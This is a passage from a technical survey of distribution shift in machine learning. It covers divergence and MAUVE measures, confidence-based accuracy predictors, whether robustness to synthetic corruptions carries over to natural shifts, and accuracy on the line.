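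Both calculations are correct and use the same nine frequencies. The orders differ because Jensen–Shannon divergence gives extra weight to a word that one domain never uses, while the domain classifier's accuracy depends only on how much probability has moved. The Jensen–Shannon order suits a sentiment classifier that fails on unfamiliar words, and the order by accuracy suits one that fails when the proportions of familiar words change.

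### Measures with two parts

If a shift can be large in one respect and small in another, it may be better to report two numbers. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, do this for features $z$ that don't determine the correct label, such as the colour of an aeroplane. Let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions. Some features occur in only one of the two datasets (the set $\mathcal{S}$) and others occur in both (the set $\mathcal{T}$). Then

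$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac12\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac12\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Diversity shift, $D_{\text{div}}$, measures how much of the data in two datasets has features that are missing from the other dataset. Correlation shift, $D_{\text{cor}}$, measures how much the link between shared features and labels differs between the two. Both lie between 0 and 1. To estimate them, Ye and colleagues train a network to predict which dataset an image and its label came from. They then estimate how common each of the network's internal features is in the two datasets, and use this to count the feature towards either diversity shift or correlation shift.

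They tried the measures on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits printed in red or green. A number $\rho$ sets how colour goes with the label, and it was 0.1 in training. One test set changed $\rho$ to 0.9, which reversed the link. Another left $\rho$ at 0.1 but made the digits blue. The table compares their two measures with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard distance based on differences between average features:

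| Change in the test data | MMD | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between colour and label reversed | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Digits made blue | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.00 |

By MMD the first change is barely a shift at all. For a classifier that goes by colour, it is a disaster.

The two numbers still don't rank shifts by severity, and Ye and colleagues warn that they don't indicate how difficult a shift is. They propose using the numbers to choose a training method. In their experiments, none of 15 methods designed for OOD generalisation consistently beat ordinary training both on datasets dominated by diversity shift and on those dominated by correlation shift. The measures can also detect changes that people would miss. The new ImageNet test set was built to mirror the original, and the images look much the same, but its estimated correlation shift is noticeable.

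Measuring correlation shift requires target labels, as does measuring the concept shift of Zhang and colleagues. To estimate concept shift, they train one network on the source and another on the target, and use the two networks in place of the labelling rules. If the source network misclassifies sketches that the target network classifies correctly, the disagreement counts as concept shift, even though people would label a dog as a dog in either style. The estimate therefore already includes much of the harm that a distance was supposed to predict.

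### How well word frequencies predict the drops

Calderon and colleagues checked how closely the Jensen–Shannon divergence tracks both kinds of drop. They computed Spearman's rank correlation for each model, which is 1 if distance and drop put the shifts in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, and then averaged over models. The first four columns of numbers are for fine-tuned models:

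| Task | Average divergence | Average drop | Correlation with source drop | Correlation with target drop | Correlation with target drop, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 0.23 | 3.45 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.32 | 2.72 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 0.27 | 22.99 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Question answering | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
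| Question generation | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Summarisation | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Title generation | 0.18 | 1.24 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

The highest correlation is 0.73, for fine-tuned sentiment models. If distances and drops were roughly normally distributed, this would mean that the divergence orders about 77% of pairs of shifts correctly, which would be useful when choosing between two sources of training data. A correlation of 0.16 would mean about 55%, barely better than chance. Most correlations in the table are 0.16 or lower.

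Calderon and colleagues observe that the correlations tend to be stronger where the drops are larger. This makes sense, since there isn't much to predict when nearly every shift is harmless, but it doesn't explain everything. Models that judged whether one sentence follows from another lost 2.72 points on average, not much less than the sentiment models, yet the divergence was almost useless for predicting their drops.

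For fine-tuned models, the divergence tracks the target drop better than the source drop in every task, probably in part because the divergence is symmetric. The source drop includes the in-domain difference, which changes sign when source and target are swapped, while the divergence stays the same. The correlation between the divergence and the in-domain difference over all ordered pairs of domains must therefore be exactly zero, so differences in difficulty act as noise when we use the divergence to predict source drops.

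The few-shot correlations are close to zero, but they are based on little data. Each few-shot experiment used only three domains, which gave six shifts and three distances.

A distance measured in one task also cannot be used to predict the drop in performance in another. Question answering has a slightly larger average divergence than aspect-based sentiment analysis (0.30 versus 0.27), but its average drop is nearly 40 times smaller.

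It is not clear which measure should replace word frequencies. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues compared 12 measures on 130 shifts, using the language model DistilBERT, and no measure was best for all three tasks. For labelling parts of speech, the domain classifier had the highest correlation with the drop in performance (0.48). For finding names in text, a version of MMD had the highest (0.50). For sentiment, a relative of the Jensen–Shannon divergence did (0.72), with Jensen–Shannon itself at 0.71 and the domain classifier at 0.54. Cosine distance, which is popular because it is simple, had a correlation of almost zero for two of the three tasks.

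Their sentiment result, for source drops, is much higher than the correlation of 0.43 that Calderon and colleagues found for almost the same measure. The two studies used different models and sets of domains, so a correlation measured on one set of domains may not hold on another, even within a single task.

### Prompts from other months, users and places

With chatbot data, researchers can compare several kinds of natural shift at once. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI models. They divided the English prompts by time, by user group (how early people joined and how much they used the service) and by region, and built 192 pairs of training and test data.

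Their main measure is MAUVE. It first turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers taken here from the language model under study. It then clusters the embeddings, so that each dataset becomes a histogram over the same clusters. Call the histograms $P$ and $Q$. For mixtures $R_w = wP + (1-w)Q$, with $w$ between 0 and 1, MAUVE measures how poorly the mixture approximates $P$ and how poorly it approximates $Q$. These pairs trace a curve, and the area under it is the score. A score near 1 means the datasets are very similar, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap.

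To measure harm, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on each training set. A second model, fine-tuned on data from the test group, served as the reference. Both answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which response was better. Averaged over the three base models, the results were:

| Difference between training and test | MAUVE | Overlap in wording (BLEU) | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won | Ties |
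|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | 0.57 | – | – | – |

The paper summarises the harm as a "73% average loss", which is the share of comparisons that a model lost to one trained on target data, averaged over all settings. The figure doesn't measure how far accuracy or quality fell, because a slightly worse response counts as a loss just as a useless one does. The share of wins also matters, because on the time axis the models lost 44% of comparisons but won 37%, which puts them only a little behind the reference.

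As the time between training and test data grows, the prompts become less similar by MAUVE and the models lose more often. But the number of months would have given the same order without embeddings. Across regions, MAUVE also agrees with the loss rates to some extent. Prompts from California and Tokyo were unusually similar, with a MAUVE score of 0.54, and models trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of comparisons on Californian ones, compared with the average of 88%.

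The distances do not put shifts along different axes in the same order as the loss rates. A change of user group is a smaller shift than a change of time on all four of the paper's measures, including MAUVE and BLEU, but its loss rate is twice as high. The shift for user groups is slightly smaller even than for random samples when measured by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the new prompts.

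Some of that contrast comes from the design. On the time axis, the reference model was trained on all months up to the test month, including the early months used to train the other model. This made the two models more alike than the pairs on the other axes, so a loss was less likely. User groups and regions make a fairer comparison because in both cases the reference was trained only on the test group. Their MAUVE scores are far apart, at 0.61 and 0.05, but their loss rates are almost the same, at 87% and 88%. However, the rate for regions could not have been much higher, so a real difference in harm might be hidden. The losses also occurred in both directions between groups, so they cannot be explained by some groups simply providing better training data.

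### Predictions that use the model

If models differ in their sensitivity to shift, a prediction of accuracy could take the model into account. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) compared predictions that do this with predictions that don't, using 12 image networks trained on ImageNet. They learned how accuracy falls as each distance grows on some synthetic corruptions, then used this relation to predict accuracy on other shifts.

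The distances predicted accuracy well on new synthetic corruptions. The Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of a network's features, had a mean error of 3.9 points. On natural shifts, such as drawings or video frames of the same kinds of object, every distance did worse than simply using the network's average confidence in its answers as the predicted accuracy, which had an error of 9.2 points. Distances based on domain classifiers were hardly better than assuming accuracy would not fall, which gave an error of 23 points.

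Guillory and colleagues did best with the difference in average confidence between the original images and the new ones. Its mean error was 3.9 points on synthetic corruptions and 5.0 on natural shifts. Networks are often overconfident, but the excess cancels out if it is similar on both sets of images. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that researchers selected because a classifier got them wrong, the error was still 39 points.

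A related method sets a threshold on the classifier's confidence. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on held-out book reviews. We find the confidence level that 90% of those reviews exceed, and then measure what share of kitchen reviews exceed it. If 78% do, we predict an accuracy of 78% on kitchen reviews.

These predictors need unlabelled target data, as a distance does, but they also need the classifier's outputs on those data. They can therefore predict different scores for two classifiers on the same reviews, which a distance between datasets can't do. However, each prediction is about one model's test score rather than the two domains themselves, so a new model requires a new prediction.

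The forecasts are more reliable for some shifts than for others. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten predictors with 1,444 models on 29 datasets. For each dataset, they computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance across models. Nine of the ten predictors had a correlation above 0.7 on CIFAR-10-C, a set of synthetic corruptions, but none did on iWildCam, the wildlife-camera photographs. The difference in confidence had a correlation of 0.88 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.96 on the new ImageNet test set, but −0.23 on Amazon reviews by new customers and −0.75 on a set of chest X-rays.

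These correlations show whether a predictor can pick the best model for a given dataset, but a predictor that does this well could still be bad at picking the mildest shift for a given model.

The predictors don't always fail on natural shifts. Nine of the ten also worked on the photographs in NICO++, where the surroundings change a great deal. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the shift is mostly in the inputs, and how they relate to the labels changes little. But on CelebA, a set of portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and nearly all the blond people in training are women. Models trained on it tend to be confident that a blond man isn't blond. One predictor based on confidence had a correlation of −0.92, so it ranked the models almost exactly backwards.

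Confidence fails here for much the same reason as the unlabelled part of the bound. A classifier trained on software reviews may be very confident that "It doesn't run" is a complaint, and unlabelled mascara reviews can't show that the phrase is praise there. A modest number of labels would reveal the error, and 400 labelled reviews are enough to measure an accuracy of around 85% to within about 3.5 points.

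## Whether robustness to synthetic shifts carries over to natural ones

A few hundred labelled reviews can show how well a classifier works in a new domain, but somebody has to collect them for every domain. Synthetic shifts are much easier to produce, since an experimenter can add fog to any photograph or typing errors to any review and keep the original label. They could stand in for natural shifts, even without resembling them, as long as the models and training methods that cope best with synthetic changes also cope best with natural ones.

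Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested whether robustness to synthetic shifts carries over to natural ones, using 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. They call a shift natural if the test uses unmodified images, and synthetic if somebody altered existing images to test robustness. The models are now dated, but the paper introduced a measure of robustness that helps explain why later studies disagree.

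### Accuracy above the line

A classifier that is more accurate on the original test set is usually more accurate on the shifted one too, so high accuracy under a shift doesn't necessarily mean that a model is robust. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, but it loses 14 percentage points while the first loses 5.

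They therefore ask how accurate a model is under the shift compared with what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. To find the expected value, they took 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet with no special effort to make them robust, and fitted a line to their accuracies on the two tests. The line fits best if each accuracy $a$ is first converted to $\operatorname{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. If the line has slope $m$ and intercept $b$, the expected accuracy $\beta(a)$ under the shift satisfies

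$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(a) = m\,\operatorname{logit}(a) + b,$$

and the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose, for example, that $m = 1$ and $b = -\ln 2$, so the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. A model with 90% accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8% accuracy. A model with 75% accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, which fall to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If the first model scores 80% under the shift and the second scores 62%, their effective robustness is −1.8 and +2.0 points. The second model is more robust by this measure, although it lost 13 points and the first lost 10.

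The most accurate model in the study, EfficientNet-L2, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, a new test set built to mirror the original, the line predicts an accuracy of 79.7%, a drop of 8.6 points. The model actually scored 80.8%, a drop of 7.5 points, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points. People are about equally accurate on the two test sets, so an ideal classifier should have almost no drop.

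A model can also rise above the line by getting worse at the original test. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each modified model with the one it came from, and call the change in accuracy on the shifted data relative robustness. A model can be above the line and still have negative relative robustness. This happened with adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with tiny pixel changes chosen to fool it. On a video test that scored each network on its worst answer among nearly identical neighbouring frames, adversarially trained versions of the ResNet-50 network were on average 4.3 points above the line but 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary version.

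### Robustness to noise and robustness to new photographs

If synthetic tests were a good substitute, models with high effective robustness on one kind of shift should also have it on the other. Leaving out the standard models, Taori and colleagues found these correlations:

| Natural test | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|
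| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual poses and places) | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Video frames, first set | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Video frames, second set | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Robustness to corruptions like those in ImageNet-C helped somewhat to predict robustness on video frames, but barely helped to predict it on ObjectNet.

Robustness to some individual corruptions was more closely correlated with natural robustness than the average was. For changes in brightness, the correlation with robustness on ImageNetV2 was as high as 0.56. However, a network trained on images with altered brightness was no higher above the line on ImageNetV2 than many ordinary networks. Training on altered colour saturation showed even more clearly how little the benefit carried over to a natural shift. When the test images had altered saturation, the network trained this way lost 1 point, compared with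 12 for an ordinary network. On the video test with neighbouring frames, it lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19.

Training on more data was the only approach that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, and it didn't do so reliably. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 image classes instead of the usual 1,000 was 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures were about 1.5 points above it, but one trained on 300 million images collected by Google was 0.2 points below. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet. These were less accurate but stayed on the line, so the number of images can't be the only factor. The researchers suggest that the variety or quality of the labels may also matter.

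### Paintings, blur and shopfronts

In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues disputed an early version of these conclusions. They collected four new sets of natural images and found that training on synthetic changes did help with some of them.

The clearest gain was on ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of them. Adding altered copies of the training images, made using AugMix and DeepAugment, reduced the error to 53.2%. AugMix applies random combinations of simple image operations, and DeepAugment passes images through a second network with deliberately distorted weights. On ordinary photographs of the same classes, the error went from 7.9% to 8.0%, so the gain didn't come from a better classifier in general.

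Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. Every approach that helped with ImageNet-C, including larger networks and pretraining on more images, also helped here. Of the natural shifts, this one is the most like a synthetic shift, so we would most expect the gains to carry over to it.

Robustness to synthetic shifts didn't carry over to photographs of shopfronts. The training images came from North America, and each test changed only the country, the year or the camera. A ResNet-50 had an error rate of 27.2% under the training conditions and 56.7% in France. AugMix, a form of data augmentation, reduced the error in France only to 55.4%, and the other three kinds of augmentation slightly increased it. French shops differ in architecture and design, and it is hard to see how training with noise or distorted colours could prepare a network for that.

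Hendrycks and colleagues tested models on clothing photographs, changing the size of the garment, the viewpoint, the zoom or how much of the garment was hidden. AugMix raised the average score on these tests from 55.1 to 57.3, but it also raised the score on unshifted photographs from 77.6 to 80.4. The researchers conclude that no method improved the shifted score much beyond what the unshifted score would explain.

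### How both studies can be right

Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their own study, which makes it possible to follow one network across several shifts. The ResNet-50 with both kinds of augmentation had the following effective robustness:

| Test | Points above or below the line |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-C corruptions | +14.2 |
| ImageNet-R | +10.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | −0.1 |

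Robustness to synthetic changes appears to carry over on ImageNet-R but not on ImageNetV2, so a study that tested only one of them could reach the opposite conclusion from a study that tested only the other. Hendrycks and colleagues explain the gain on ImageNet-R by texture. Ordinary networks rely heavily on texture, and paintings and toys have different textures from the real objects. Augmentation distorts texture, so networks trained with it learn to rely on texture less. This helps little on ImageNetV2, because its photographs are much like the original ones.

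The correlation also depends on which models are included. Across all the non-standard models, robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.35 with robustness on ImageNet-R. When Taori and colleagues left out the adversarially trained models and those trained on more data, the correlation rose to 0.76. A network trained on Instagram pictures may have seen many paintings and toys, which would help it on ImageNet-R without making it robust to noise. Including such networks weakens the correlation, even if augmentation does what Hendrycks and colleagues say it does.

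The third choice is the score. Suppose that a model's ordinary accuracy is $A$, and that its accuracies under a synthetic and a natural shift are

$$C = A - c + u, \qquad N = A - n + v,$$

where $c$ and $n$ are fixed losses and $u$ and $v$ are unrelated differences between models. If $A$ has a standard deviation of 10 points and $u$ and $v$ have standard deviations of 2, the correlation between $C$ and $N$ is

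$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 2^2} \approx 0.96.$$

But once we subtract what $A$ predicts, only $u$ and $v$ are left, and their correlation is zero. Real data may show the same effect. Taori and colleagues discuss earlier work that found correlations of about 0.95 between accuracy on altered colours and robustness on video. Their own correlations, which correct for ordinary accuracy, were between 0.1 and 0.5, but they also used a more carefully cleaned set of videos.

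The correlation of 0.96 is useful for choosing the most accurate classifier for a new domain, although we would probably have chosen the same one using the ordinary test. But to predict whether training against noise will make a given classifier more robust to natural shifts, we need the correlation that remains after correcting for ordinary accuracy.

### Shifts made from labelled attributes

Noise and blur are only one way to produce a controlled shift. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, instead started with images that have several labelled attributes $y^1, \dots, y^K$, such as shape, colour or the hospital where a slide was made. One attribute is the label to predict. They write the distribution of attributes and images as

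$$p(y^1,\dots,y^K,x) = p(y^1,\dots,y^K)\;p(x \mid y^1,\dots,y^K)$$

and assume that a shift changes only the first factor. The mix of attributes can change, but the way they produce an image stays the same.

Suppose that a model has to recognise shapes, and the test contains every combination of shape and colour equally often. Wiles and colleagues consider three kinds of training data:

- **Spurious correlation:** most hearts are red and most squares are blue, so the model can learn colour instead of shape.
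- **Low-data drift:** there are very few red shapes.
- **Unseen data shift:** there are no red shapes at all.

"A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift" compared 19 methods on four synthetic datasets and two natural ones, training more than 85,000 models. The natural datasets were iWildCam (wildlife photographs) and Camelyon17 (images of tissue from different hospitals). Pretraining on ImageNet and augmentation often did better than ordinary training (ERM), but the best method depended on the type of shift. Pretraining was best for low-data drift, while the best method for spurious correlations was a network that learned to change one attribute of an image, such as its colour, and so could generate the missing combinations of attributes.

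With unseen data, pretraining did best on the synthetic datasets. On the natural datasets, augmentation or DANN did best for the tissue images, and two other network architectures did best for the wildlife photographs. A researcher relying on the synthetic results would therefore not have chosen the best method for either natural dataset.

Wiles and colleagues conclude that nobody can choose the best method from the dataset alone. They explain that augmentation helps when it imitates an attribute that really varies. Randomly changing the colours was essential on two of the synthetic datasets but harmful on the tissue images. Even within one dataset, results depend on the task. The methods differed when models had to recognise shapes in unseen colours, but every method was perfect when models had to recognise colours on unseen shapes. To choose well, we would need to know which attributes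 will change and which ones determine the label, and we seldom know this for natural domains.

### Several shifts at once

Natural domains usually differ in more than one attribute, so Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) combined the three kinds of shift in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. For example, they linked colour to the label while leaving some backgrounds out of training. They tested 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of source and target data, using more than 100,000 models. Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, though adding another shift to a spurious correlation made little difference.

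Jeon and colleagues also found that a method that improved results on one shift tended to improve them on others, even when it was designed for only one kind. This seems to contradict Taori and colleagues, but 165 of the 168 pairs came from five datasets whose attributes Jeon and colleagues controlled. The finding is therefore mostly about whether robustness carries over from one controlled shift to another.

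The other three pairs used natural shifts, in wildlife photographs, tissue images and satellite images. Jeon and colleagues say that these results agree with the controlled ones, but their averages support this only for pretrained networks:

| Method | Controlled data, no pretraining | Natural data, no pretraining | Controlled data, pretrained | Natural data, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18, % correct | 62.4 | 53.9 | 81.5 | 61.6 |
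| Average of four kinds of augmentation, % correct | 69.8 | 51.2 | 83.7 | 68.3 |

Without pretraining, augmentation gained 7 points on the controlled data but lost nearly 3 on the natural data. With pretraining, it helped on both, and helped more on the natural data.

The same pattern appears if we rank all 17 methods that use ResNet-18 by their published averages. The rank correlation between controlled and natural data is 0.20 without pretraining and 0.66 with it. These values are rough, because there were only three natural datasets and many of the scores are close together. But they suggest that a controlled test can be a fair guide to how methods rank on natural data when networks are pretrained, and a poor one when they are trained from scratch.

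Jeon and colleagues also tested seven vision-language models, including GPT-4o, without any further training. These averaged 82% on the controlled data and 32% on the natural data. The gap may look like a failure to carry over, but much of it could be difficulty. Finding a tumour in a tissue image is harder than telling a square from a heart, and there is no score from a familiar domain to compare with. (The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.)

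### Natural edits and artificial typing errors

In text, synthetic shifts are often typing errors. For example, *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) inserts, deletes, swaps and replaces characters at three levels, using the keyboard layout to make the replacements plausible. The levels can be set exactly, but the researchers state that the results aren't meant to represent what users naturally write. At the highest level, the errors may remove information needed for the task. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of much earlier work, where researchers chose edits to probe a model rather than to reproduce what users do.

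Wikipedia's edit history provides natural changes to compare with synthetic ones. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) took question-answering tests based on Wikipedia passages and replaced each passage with a later version, keeping the questions and answers the same. They used only passages that still contained the answer to at least one question. On SQuAD, a standard question-answering test, 16 fine-tuned models such as BERT lost at most about 3% of their score.

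Large language models lost more on two "challenge sets", which the researchers built from edits that had made the smaller models fail. GPT-4o lost 7.8% of its score on one set and 6.2% on the other. *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2026) reports losses of up to 28.28%. In the earlier version of the study, that figure is the result for Falcon-7B, a small and now old model. These losses don't measure the effect of an ordinary edit, because the researchers chose edits that had already caused failures.

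Without this selection, 13 language models lost an average of 3.9% on a test of yes/no questions and 22.2% on DROP, which often requires counting or arithmetic. Some of the loss on DROP may not be due to model errors, because when an editor corrects a number, the right answer to a sum can change, and the old answer may still appear somewhere in the passage.

The amount of text an edit changed had almost no correlation with whether a model failed, but the edit's position mattered more. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the cases where the smaller models all stayed correct, but in only 34.5% of those where at least one began to fail. A synthetic test that controls only the number of typing errors would therefore miss their position, which seems to matter most for these natural edits.

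Even so, training on synthetic noise made models more robust to natural edits. Wu and colleagues retrained six of the smaller models on natural edits and on 13 kinds of artificial change to characters and words, and the artificial changes sometimes helped more than the natural edits did. A synthetic change can therefore be useful for training even if it is a poor model of the natural shift, though Wu and colleagues note that their results differ from earlier ones in machine translation. For large language models, they also found that putting examples with edited passages in the prompt helped.

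*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares six kinds of change to text and points out that two of them can alter a language model's output by similar amounts while disrupting different parts of the network. Training that makes a model robust to one kind of change may therefore not make it robust to another, even if the model has similar losses on both.

Noise and blur may no longer be new to current vision-language models. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes them as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain so many examples. A corruption can also harm a model without lowering its accuracy. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models with 19 corruptions and found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the probabilities the models gave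 to possible answers less reliable.

Corruptions also test only some of what a model has to do. According to *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), they mainly make the image harder to perceive. The paper therefore also adds meaningful distractors, which can mislead a model's reasoning even if it perceives the image correctly.

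## Whether a result on one natural shift predicts the next

Results on synthetic shifts don't always predict results on natural ones, so researchers could test on natural shifts instead. But a natural test set covers only one of the domains a model may face. If a classifier trained on book reviews does well on kitchen reviews, we can safely conclude that it will also do well on airline reviews, or at least beat a rival that did worse on kitchen reviews, only if results on different natural shifts tend to be correlated.

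### Accuracy on the line

There is good evidence that a result on one natural shift often predicts the next. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared more than 3,000 models on a range of shifts. For each shift, they trained many models on the same source data, then scored every model on held-out source data and on the shifted data. They plotted each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis.

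Both axes use a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Like the logit that Taori and colleagues used, the probit stretches the scale near 100%, where each further percentage point is harder to gain.

On these axes the points often fall close to a straight line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. The $R^2$ values show how close, with 1 for a perfect fit:

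| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images of ten kinds of object) | New test set that mirrors the original | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same kinds of object, images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
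| Wildlife photographs, pretrained networks | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The line usually differed from the diagonal, so the models lost accuracy, but by a predictable amount. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern networks. Training for longer, or on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10, moved a model along the line but not off it.

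This would be very useful if it held for every natural shift. Suppose the line for kitchen reviews has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5. A classifier that scores 90% on book reviews should then score about 78% on kitchen reviews, and one that scores 95% should score about 87%. We would know that the second was better on kitchen reviews without testing either one there. If the line for airline reviews also sloped upwards, the classifiers would rank in the same order in all three domains.

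We might not even need labels from the new distribution. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures how often two networks give the same answer, which doesn't require knowing the right one. Where accuracy is on the line, agreement between networks also follows a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept, so we can fit the line on unlabelled reviews and use it to estimate accuracy.

However, each shift has its own line. An intercept of −0.5 for kitchen reviews tells us nothing about the intercept for airline reviews. Even with perfect lines, a result on one shift would predict which classifier does best on the next, but not how well it does. (Every model would also have an effective robustness of zero.)

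Miller and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show how such lines can arise. Suppose there are two equally common classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and the inputs in each class scatter around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ directions. A linear classifier whose weights $\theta$ have length 1 then has an accuracy of $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. Now let the shift change $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. Then

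$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\theta\cdot(\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta)}{\gamma\sigma} = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta.$$

The first term alone gives a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The second term is tiny when $d$ is large, because a random direction is almost at right angles to any weights that don't depend on it. So the line appears when the shift is unrelated to what the models learned. If the shift changes the features they rely on, the second term can be large, and larger for some models than for others.

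Some of the shifts in the study showed no clear linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. On Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from different hospitals, networks with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new hospital. When Gaussian noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an $R^2$ of only 0.44. This rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, as an extension of the theory predicts.

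In 2023, Teney, Lin and colleagues found several natural datasets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Researchers therefore can't assume that the two accuracies rise together on a given dataset without checking.

### Shifts that leave a shortcut intact

The models with the highest in-distribution accuracy often do best under a shift too, which is puzzling because models can gain accuracy from spurious correlations. Suppose that most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, an example from *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford HAI, 2025). A classifier that uses the background gains accuracy on such photographs, but should lose it on photographs of cows on beaches. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on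 the Line Misspecified?* that in most benchmarks such correlations still help after the shift.

They derive a condition that a shift must meet to reveal whether a model relies on spurious features. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, states a version of this condition in words. The spurious correlation must reverse in the test data, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. When the condition holds, accuracy on the line disappears.

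An invented example shows why a slight weakening isn't enough. Suppose a classifier adds a score for the animal's shape to $w$ times a score for the background. In training, both scores average 1 for cows and −1 for camels, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. Under the shift, the background score averages $r$ for cows and $-r$ for camels. The classifier's accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+wr}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right),$$

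which gives these percentages:

| Weight on background, $w$ | In-distribution ($r=1$) | Link halved ($r=0.5$) | Link gone ($r=0$) | Link reversed ($r=-1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| 1/3 | 90 | 87 | 83 | 74 |
| 1 | 92 | 86 | 76 | 50 |

When the link is halved, both classifiers that use the background still beat the one that ignores it, so a benchmark with this shift would favour classifiers that use this shortcut. When the link disappears or reverses, the ranking is the opposite of the in-distribution one.

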